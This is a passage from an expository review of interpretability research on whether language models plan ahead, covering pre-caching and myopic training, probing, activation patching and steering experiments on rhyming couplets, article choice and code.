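Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there, while those with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions. *Myopic training* removes the terms with j > i. Later positions can still use earlier states, but training no longer rewards storing information purely for later use. The *myopia gap* is the error of a myopic model minus that of an ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small.

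Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ that is either 0 or 1, and it has to output

yₙ = zₙ Σᵢ₌₁¹⁰ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ)xₙ.

When the switch is off, the model repeats its current number. When it is on, the model has to add up the sines for the previous ten positions. A small model has trouble calculating ten sines at once, so it works better if it calculates each one when its number arrives and stores it. The ordinary models seem to have learned to do this. Linear probes could read the sine of the current number after the first layer, and a linear probe can't calculate sin(10x) from x itself.

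With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a normalised error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with the switch on only 1% of the time, when about 90% of the stored sines would never be needed, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic one's was 1.10.

The results for real language were quite different. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, from scratch. The ordinary model had an error of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a model that could use no information from earlier positions 5.33. Earlier states were therefore very useful, but breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit at this scale, because nearly all of it was available without training the model to prepare for later tokens.

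Wu and colleagues then compared Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights upwards, the gap grew with size, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. However, the models had already been through ordinary training before the experiment continued it in ordinary or myopic form, so part of the gap might reflect how much the switch to myopic training disrupted what a model had learned. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

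Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later added a third explanation, *circuit sharing*, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the model may also compute it at others, where it helps predict neither the next token nor any later one. A "rabbit" feature might appear at a line break because the model has learned to compute it wherever the text mentions carrots.

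Rofin and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They looked at squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, and estimated how much each part of the training signal had contributed to the model's representation of those squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive effect, with a larger estimate for sharing. When they applied their method to a pretrained language model, the features with extremely high or low influence on future tokens tended to involve formal domains such as code.

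None of this work shows that a pre-cached state is a plan. The stored sines were inputs to later answers, and the model stored them whether or not it would need them. Similarly, a language model might store the sound of "grab it" because rhymes often matter later, without having picked a word. Myopic training does provide evidence about why a state exists, which matters if a state's function depends on its history in training.

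### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 first lines, half ending in "grab it" and half in "night". After "grab it", the model ends its own line with "rabbit" 400 times and "habit" 100 times. After "night", it writes "light" 400 times and "sight" 100 times.

| Method of prediction (invented numbers) | Correct out of 1,000 |
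|---|---|
| Always guess "rabbit" | 400 |
| Guess the commonest rhyme for the last word of the prompt | 800 |
| Probe on the state at the line break | 950 |

The probe does far better than the 400 correct guesses, but most of that lead comes from the rhyme. It gets 150 more right than the prompt baseline, perhaps because the model's state also reflects whether the first line mentioned a carrot. A better prompt baseline might have used that information too.

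Suppose the researchers then erase everything about the ending from the state at the line break and run the model again. In one model, all 1,000 endings stay the same, because it attends directly to "carrot" and "grab it" when it reaches the last word. In another model, 600 endings change. The probe would have scored 950 on both, although only the second model was using the information the probe read from the state.

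## Testing whether an early state causes the later word

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers have to change the state and see whether the ending changes too. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the carrot couplet, and the result surprised them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the team had set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't plan ahead. They expected it to select "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, as a word that both made sense and rhymed.

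### Finding the "rabbit" features

Lindsey and colleagues found their features with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a substitute for the model's neurons that does approximately the same job using features. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls the model with this substitute in place the *replacement model*.

The researchers ran the couplet through the replacement model and worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to calculate how much each active feature had contributed to it, directly or through other features. This produced an *attribution graph*, a map of which features strengthened or weakened which others. They removed the weak links and manually grouped features with related meanings.

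The graph led back to the line break after "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features at "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then contributed to other features, at the end of the second line, that make the model write "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues also found features for fragments of sound, such as words containing "ab". The graph starts from "rabbit" and leaves out weak contributions, so it isn't a complete list of the words active at the line break.

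### What the replacement model can miss

The replacement model doesn't reproduce Haiku exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues add corrections for each prompt. They can't interpret these corrections, which leaves part of the computation unexplained. The replacement model also uses attention patterns copied from Haiku. The graph can therefore show that information from the line break reached the end of the second line, but not why Haiku attended to the line break.

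The set of features also has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the features needed to detect a plan.

A feature's label can also mislead readers about what the feature does. One feature in Haiku's late layers becomes active just before "rabbit" but makes that word less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence.

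For these reasons, they treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in Haiku itself. Their method holds the internal activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement between the graph and the model, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature taken from a different poem, the line ended in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They sampled the line 500 times in each experiment to estimate how likely each ending was.

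They also tested whether the position of the steering mattered by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the steering had made Haiku more likely to write "green" in general, it should have worked at other positions too.

In a wider test on a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. With only 25 poems, the true success rate could easily be ten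 percentage points higher or lower.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how often Haiku plans a word of its own. Suppression is better evidence that Haiku was using its own state, because the researchers only weakened something that was already there. Together, the two experiments make a strong case that Haiku planned ahead in the carrot couplet, but they don't establish how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and warn that the limits of their tools biased which cases they selected.

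The experiments showed less about "habit". Its features were active at the line break, and Haiku wrote "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". Perhaps Haiku already had "habit" as a second choice. But "grab it" was still in the text, so Haiku could instead have found the rhyme later, when "rabbit" was no longer available. The words before the ending could help distinguish these possibilities. Neither suppressing "rabbit" nor replacing both words with "green" shows whether "habit" influenced the original line.

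### Newer Claude models

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the couplet on a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The description of the state at the line break mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted both versions back into internal states. They then steered Opus with the difference between the two, Δ, by changing the original state h as follows:

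h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The bars stand for the size of a state, so at α = 0.5 the addition is half as large as the state. At about that strength and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

However, the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)". The experiment supports the claim that the state at the line break influences the ending, but it also suggests that the edited state was a poor imitation of whatever Opus forms when it writes normally.

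Another paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), describes an experiment on a rhyme by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the model's internal state that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that word immediately or later. After "The soldier marched into the night," the direction for "fight" was prominent at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". However, they did this at every token position, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the state at the line break, unlike the one with Haiku.

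### Reading a rhyme and redirecting it

Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University used cheaper methods to study 14 open models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In *Where's the Plan?*, they define two terms:

- A state at a particular position and layer contains a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can read the coming rhyme word from it substantially better than from states at other positions.
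- A position and layer form a *causally active planning site* if replacing the state there with one from a run heading for a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

A representation can be planning-compatible without meeting the checklist's condition of early presence, because the definition compares positions only with one another, not with what simple cues would reveal. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the probe at the line break might detect only the sound of the first line.

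The test used linear probes trained on 1,000 couplets and evaluated on another 200. In Gemma-3, the probe at the line break beat the probe at the first token of the second line by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear gap, though most of the smaller ones didn't. By this standard, all three families had representations compatible with planning at the line break.

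For the causal test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or the same line ending in "fear", and both prompts began the second line with "and hoped that". The model then continued the "fright" prompt with its states at one position replaced, in all layers at once, by those from the "fear" prompt. If the patch worked, the new line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". Ma and Rui drew 20 samples for each pair, so each percentage below comes from 100 lines.

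| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word of the first line | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break, so Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the eleven with a causally active planning site there.

Patching one layer at a time showed at which depth the line break starts to matter. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the state at "fright" worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and its effect peaked at 63% at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Before layer 30, the rhyme information is still at "fright", so changing that state changes what the line break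 receives. After that, the line break has its own copy, which the model uses to write the second line. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

The high percentages for the last word of the first line aren't evidence of planning. Changing the state at "fright" in effect changes the word the model has to rhyme with, so a model that improvised its rhyme would also write a different ending. The same caution applies to *What's the plan?*, which found that steering at the end of the first line could change the rhyme, and some of the words before it, in models with as few as 1 billion weights. According to Ma and Rui, the steering in that work took effect at the last word in most of the open models.

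The line-break result for Gemma-3-27B is more informative, but Ma and Rui counted any word in the new rhyme family as a success. Their patches therefore show that an early state causes the rhyme, but not that it determines the specific word. The state might contain only the sound of "fear", and Gemma might choose "appear" when it reaches the end of the line. The injections into Haiku are a more specific test, because the researchers chose "green" in advance and counted how often Haiku produced it.

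### How a word can be readable but unused

The patching results suggest that Llama-3.1-70B gets the rhyme from "fright" in the first line when it produces the rhyming word. Replacing the copy at the line break therefore makes little difference, even though a probe can read it. The copy may be a by-product of circuits that the model also uses for other kinds of text, if storing information at line breaks is useful there.

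Whether a model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with several different tasks, and could read "Spanish" from its internal states at similar rates in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those states. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. So if a tester shows that a model uses a state when writing couplets, they can't assume it uses a similar state when writing prose.

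Even when a model uses the information, a probe may read it mostly from a part of the state that has little effect on the output. The same researchers examined questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, where the model must first identify the animal as a spider. They built probes for the intermediate concept and split each probe's direction into two parts. Swapping the smaller part, which accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped it from acting through the smaller part. Steering along a probe's direction may therefore fail even though the model uses the concept.

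### What a failed patch leaves open

If a tester replaces the state at the line break and the model still writes its original rhyme, the model may be taking the rhyme from the first line again, as Llama seems to do. In that case, the patch shows only that the line-break state doesn't determine the ending while the first line is available. A tester could then block later positions from attending to the last word of the first line and repeat the patch. If the ending now changed, the line-break state would be a backup source for the rhyme.

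The model might also store or carry the same information in several places. Each attention layer contains multiple *heads*, which move information separately. Ma and Rui looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word of the first line, and replaced the outputs of several at once. The new rhyme almost never appeared when they replaced the top three, but it appeared in 46% of lines when they replaced the top five.

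They confirmed this with a stricter method called *path patching*. They changed only the state at the last word of the first line, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted them into an otherwise unmodified run. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, or 90% of the peak effect of patching the whole state. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% is imprecise because it rests on five pairs of prompts, but testing heads one at a time would clearly have given the wrong answer.

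A patch can also fail because it is at the wrong layer. Besides steering Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced its whole line-break state with the one reconstructed from the "mouse" description, but the ending didn't change. When they did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, the model consistently wrote "mouse". They suggest that the plan in Opus might matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their reconstruction may have been inaccurate.

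Successful patches can be ambiguous too. Ma and Rui point out that the state at the line break might influence the output only when someone inserts it artificially. Combining patching with suppression helps because suppression tests the effect of the model's own state.

### Controls for steering and patching

If a tester adds the "green" direction at the line break and "rabbit" disappears, the result shows very little, because any large disturbance might have the same effect. The tester should also add random directions of the same size and compare the results. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 lines in each condition.

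| Change at the line break | "rabbit" | "green" | Another sensible ending | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| Random direction, same size as "green" at normal strength | 55 | 0 | 41 | 4 |
| "Green" at half strength | 35 | 25 | 37 | 3 |
| "Green" at normal strength | 5 | 70 | 15 | 10 |
| "Green" at triple strength | 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The random direction barely changes the endings, so the effect of "green" isn't just due to disturbing the model. But a model may be insensitive to most random directions, so a state from real but unrelated text is a stricter control. Ma and Rui used a state from a sentence about pleasant weather, and in another control they replaced the state with zeros. Neither control produced the new rhyme more than occasionally. However, they reported these controls only for patches at the last word of the first line, not at the line break,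 which is the position their main finding concerns.

Testers should also inject words from different rhyme families. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so a model that ends its line with "green" is following the injected word even though that breaks the rhyme. If a tester injects only "habit", which does rhyme, a line ending in "habit" could mean that the model follows the injected word, or that it would have ended on some rhyme anyway and the injection only made "habit" more likely. For patching, using some source poems with a new rhyme and others with the same rhyme but a different likely last word helps. If only the poems with a new rhyme change the output, the state probably carries the sound and not a particular word.

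Steering at several strengths shows whether the effect grows gradually and whether it appears at strengths close to those the model produces by itself. An effect that appears only at several times the natural strength, like the switch from opposites to synonyms in Haiku, is better evidence of what the model can be made to do than of what it normally does. Reporting only the strongest setting can also hide damage. In the invented table, triple strength is best at removing "rabbit", but half of the text is broken.

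Testers need to check that the text stays fluent, and to count broken lines separately instead of dropping them. Ideally, the people judging the lines don't know which intervention produced each one. Some cases are debatable. For example, with "green" injected, Haiku followed a first line about a bot named Claude with "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but a little strange.

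Finally, as with probes, researchers should choose the layer and strength using one set of poems and measure the effect on another. Ma and Rui's 63% is the best result from a search over Gemma's layers on the same five pairs of prompts, so it is probably somewhat too high. Their 67% comes from replacing all layers together, so it doesn't have this problem.

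## Testing whether the target shapes the words before it

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the words before the rhyme changed too. The original line ended in "like a starving rabbit" and the new one in "a powerful habit", so each noun had an adjective that suited it. If Haiku had written "like a starving habit", the state at the line break would still have influenced the ending, but there would be no sign that the model had prepared for it. In Bratman's theory, someone who intends an end looks for means to it. For a model writing a line of verse, the means are the words before the target.

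A model's early state can lead it to write a target word later without affecting the words in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". The state at "Texas" may already contain "Austin", and erasing it might stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

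Hanna and Ameisen also re-examined the animal stories from Dong et al. Probes could predict the coming animal fairly well in some models. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the state at the end of each prompt, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they tested, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal also revealed little about which animal was coming. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but the same adjectives could describe a cat or a mouse.

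A test of backward planning therefore has two parts. Testers change the early state and check whether the words in between change. They then check whether the changed words make the new target more likely:

P(new target | altered words) > P(new target | original words).

They have to switch the steering off for this second comparison, because otherwise it could produce the new target by itself.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

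In the simplest case, the target affects only the word before it. English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, so the right article depends on the next word.

Take the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next noun should be "accountant" with a probability of 80%, "bookkeeper" with 15% and "auditor" with 5%. If no adjective comes first, the probability of each article is the sum over the nouns that need it:

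P(an) = P(accountant) + P(auditor) = 85%
P(a) = P(bookkeeper) = 15%.

The program now draws an article. If it draws "an", "bookkeeper" is ruled out and the probability of "accountant" rises to 80/85 (about 94%). If it draws "a", the model has to write "bookkeeper", insert an adjective or make a grammatical mistake. The article therefore affects which noun follows, and a model can't choose it reliably without some information about what comes next. The model can have that information without having chosen a single noun, since two different nouns contribute to the probability of "an" in this example.

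A correct article proves little by itself, because "a" is much more common than "an". Hanna and Ameisen used descriptions of 458 professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would have been right 77% of the time. The two smallest of their five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, did always write "a". Larger models did better on the descriptions that called for "an", and the 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of them right.

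To test whether the noun influenced the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represented the noun and were already active at "is". They set these features to zero where a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Removing the features made "an" less likely where it was the right answer, and strengthening them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", perhaps because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve the results.

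Noun features, such as those for "accountant", seem to work largely through other features that promote the article. They might instead promote "an" directly, because "an" and "accountant" often occur together, without the model working out which article the noun needs. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all the others, so that only the noun features' direct effect on the output remained. The effect was much weaker, and strengthening the noun features now did harm as often as it helped.

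Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. To address this, Hanna and Ameisen used sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". A model is less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit, but the results were similar. The smaller models also wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They got the subtraction right when they reached the number, but they didn't use the answer to choose the verb one word earlier.

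The same models did worse in Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun. None got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few such features were active. In Chinese, the measure word between a number and a noun depends on the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped noun features between ten Chinese sentences, and the expected measure word appeared in up to 52% of cases, with larger models generally doing better. So a model that plans backward for one piece of grammar may not do so for another.

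### Whether the model uses the sound of the coming word

If a model prepares for the next word, its choice of "a" or "an" should follow the word's sound, not its spelling. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested this on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. They trained a linear classifier on each model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. For training they used words whose spelling and sound match, such as "banana" and "apple", and for testing they used exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The classifier got 41 of 41 exceptions right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma, so the embeddings contain information about the sound.

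The classifier also gave Kim and Lee a direction, d, that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. They used it to build artificial words the models had never seen. For each one, they generated a realistic embedding, removed its component along d to get z̃, and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z̃ + αd.

They put the artificial word into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and had the model translate it, starting from "I saw". As they moved the word from the consonant end of the scale to the vowel end, all three models shifted from "a" towards "an". The models can't have memorised the article for a word that didn't exist, so they must have been applying something like a general rule.

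In this test, the prompt already contains the noun, and the model only has to translate it. Kim and Lee also studied the position where the model predicts the article, using the Future Lens method of Pal and colleagues. They report that the model predicts the coming noun there and uses that noun's sound to select the article. This is the mechanism that backward planning requires, over a distance of one word. It also appeared in models about as small as those that always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's study. The task may explain the difference, since translating a given noun is easier than working one out from a description.

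### Steering answers in 23 models

In *What's the plan?* (ICLR 2026), Jim Maar and colleagues looked for backward planning in 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models had between 1 and 32 billion weights and included both base and instruction-tuned versions.

They say a model plans backward whenever it uses an early representation of the target to generate the words leading up to it. They call the planning *successful* if the representation also helps cause the target and those words make the target more likely. Hanna and Ameisen are stricter and count it as backward planning only if the words leading up to the target suit it.

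For question answering, Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". They wrote 13 training questions for each noun and calculated the model's average internal state near the end of the questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

s = 1.5 × (average state for "whale" questions − average state for "elephant" questions).

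Adding this vector at a single token near the end of a new question made the target noun more common in the answers and shifted the article before it toward the one that fits the target. Both effects appeared in all 23 models. But when the question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the target much less often than questions written for that target did.

The change of article is consistent with backward planning, but the steering vector might also contain "a" separately from the noun, because "whale" and "elephant" questions lead to answers with different articles as well as different nouns. Hanna and Ameisen had frozen the other parts of the model to rule out a direct effect, but Maar and colleagues did not.

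A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B partly separates the two. The model had to say how many keys someone had left after losing four of seven, in an answer starting with "Now there". Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When Maar and colleagues instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But this prompt was unusually favourable. Across all the test questions, steering produced the target number in at most 9% of cases.

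### Separating planning from improvisation

Nainani and colleagues wanted a definition that would work for any task and any distance between the early state and the target. They count a feature as planning for a target if it meets two criteria. The target has to be among the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes, which they call *future-token encoding*. The feature also needs *precursor influence*, which means that suppressing it early and letting the model continue has three effects:

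1. the next token changes;
2. at least one token between the next token and the target changes; and
3. the target no longer appears.

If a feature promotes the target but has an effect only immediately before the model writes it, this is labeled "improvisation". A feature that promotes no later token is labeled "neither". "Can't say" covers ambiguous cases, such as when the target is already in the prompt or steering reduces the output to nonsense.

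Testing every feature at every position would take millions of runs, so Nainani and colleagues narrow down the candidates. They find a set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token and keep those that promote a token the model writes later. They then suppress these features in groups. If a group passes, they work backwards to find the earliest position at which suppressing the group still removes the target.

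The procedure found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" mattered only at the last token. Before that, the model relied on features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Haiku and Gemma both found a rhyme for "grab it", but they seem to have found it in different ways.

Nainani and colleagues then applied the procedure to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one planning case, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began its solution with "digits", the name of the list, and then sorted the list. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with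 "max_num" instead, never sorted the list, and failed the tests.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it had features for two continuations of a formula, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model already does. However, the planning problems may have been harder, and the researchers had chosen only problems that the instruction-tuned version could solve.

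Their criteria are strict about the very next token, which has to change when the feature is suppressed. A model that planned "rabbit" at the line break but would have started the line with "His" anyway would therefore fail the test at that point. The criteria are more lenient about the words before the target, which have to change but don't have to suit it. In another of the planning cases, the model had to sort a list by the second value of each item, and suppressing a feature for "1" made it close a bracket early. The "1" then never appeared, but the early bracket would have prevented it even if the feature had only kept the bracket open. The requirement that the feature promote "1" makes this explanation less likely, but directly testing whether the altered text suits a new target would be more convincing.

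### Whether an altered line suits its new rhyme

Couplets allow such a test over a longer distance. Maar and colleagues used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and calculated a steering vector for each group from the average states for 85 first lines. They then added the vector for a new rhyme at the end of other first lines and sampled 50 continuations of each.

In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing" and Gemma-2-9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The lines diverge after two words, and "golden" goes well with "light".

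Two of their measures record how much steering changes the model's predictions along the line. They keep the text fixed and compare the model's probabilities with and without steering at each token. One measure counts how often the most likely next token is different. The other uses the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)).

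They count the tokens at which this exceeds 1. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on both measures. But these measures show only that the rhyme influences the words in between, so a line full of unsuitable words could score just as highly.

*Regeneration* tests whether the earlier words in a line lead to its rhyming word. Maar and colleagues remove the last word from a finished second line and give the rest to the model, without the first line or any steering. The model then has no reason to rhyme, so if it still ends "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light", the earlier words must have led to that ending.

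In all 23 models, lines written without steering led back to their own rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhymes appeared. Steered lines led back to the new rhyme at close to the same rate. The researchers describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed with them about 60% of the time. Tracing how it did this, they found that it usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

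They then steered the models at the end of the first line, multiplying features for the original rhyme by −3 and features for a new rhyme by 7. The larger models wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it changed as well. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than lines that differed only because of random sampling.

To find out whether the altered words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered line and had the model complete each one, with steering on and off. The first line was still there, unlike in the regeneration test.

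| Second line, without its last word | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original rhyme nearly 100% of the time | New rhyme about equally often with either line |
| Altered | Original rhyme nearly 60% of the time | New rhyme about equally often with either line |

If the altered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily from the altered line than from the original. With steering on, there was little difference. With steering off, the model still produced the original rhyme after 60% of the altered lines, compared with nearly 100% of the original lines. This drop might mean that the altered lines suited the original rhyme less well, but Hanna and Ameisen included only couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly, which inflates the higher figure. They conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward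 planning in couplets.

### Why the two rhyme studies seem to disagree

The two studies share a model family, Qwen-3, and the regeneration test gave results above chance for every model. The choice of models therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. There are several other differences:

| | *What's the plan?* | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models steered on couplets | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families | Five Qwen-3 models, up to 14 billion weights |
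| What the steering adds | The average difference between many lines with each rhyme | Features for the vowel and final consonant of one new rhyme |
| How they test the altered line | Without the first line or steering | With the first line, with steering on and off |
| What counts as success | The new rhyme returns more often than chance | The new rhyme is more likely after the altered line than after the original |

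The last two rows matter most. Suppose an altered line makes the new rhyme somewhat more likely, but much less so than the steering does. The results might look like this:

| Second line, without its last word (invented numbers) | New rhyme with no first line and no steering | New rhyme with the first line and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 40% |
| Altered | 20% | 42% |

Maar and colleagues would count the first column as successful backward planning, because 20% is well above chance. Hanna and Ameisen would see only the second column, where the steering is so strong that the choice of line hardly matters. Turning the steering off while keeping the first line wouldn't solve the problem, because the first line pulls the model back to the original rhyme. The same model could therefore produce both sets of results.

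The type of steering might also matter. Words ending in "-ight" share a sound but little else. "Golden" prepares for "light" but not for "fight", so a model that has chosen only the sound can do little to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen added features for sounds, which may be one reason they saw so little preparation. The average differences that Maar and colleagues used could also carry information about likely words and topics, since lines ending in "-ight" are probably about darkness and stars more often than other lines are.

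This would make their steering more effective, but it makes the regeneration results harder to interpret. If the steering makes a line more about the night sky, "night" or "light" becomes a natural ending even if the model never prepared for a rhyme. Ordinary lines have the same problem, because the first line sets a topic that the second tends to continue. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a particular word was less effective than steering towards a rhyme. When they tried to make models choose between "night" and "light", they could change the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B.

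The findings also partly agree on where in the line the preparation happens. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme's influence. They set the outputs of these heads to what steering would have produced, without steering the rest of the model. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on which words came next. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually had an effect only towards the end of the second.

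Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that, in a few couplets, models used features for a specific word, such as "night", just before the phrase "in the night". They also added such features while models continued simple children's stories. In one story, a girl who saw a cat and followed it became a girl who "saw a cat in the night". Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, though, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, adapted the words before it and remained coherent. The models seem to prepare for short phrases more than for whole lines.

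The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call a weak effect. Maar and colleagues count any reliable influence on the words in between as backward planning, so they find it in models with 1 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen look for models that perform the task well and choose words that suit the target, so they call the mechanisms in models with 4 and 8 billion weights "nascent". Both studies found that the effects generally grow with model size.

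A better test would combine the two designs. Researchers could take the original and altered second lines, remove the first line, switch off the steering, and compare how likely the new rhyme is after each. They could then cut both lines off two, three or four words before the end and let the model complete them. If the altered line leads to the new rhyme only when its last few words are intact, the model prepares for the rhyme only in those words. To control for topic, they could also steer towards the same subject with a different rhyme.

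### Replications and newer models

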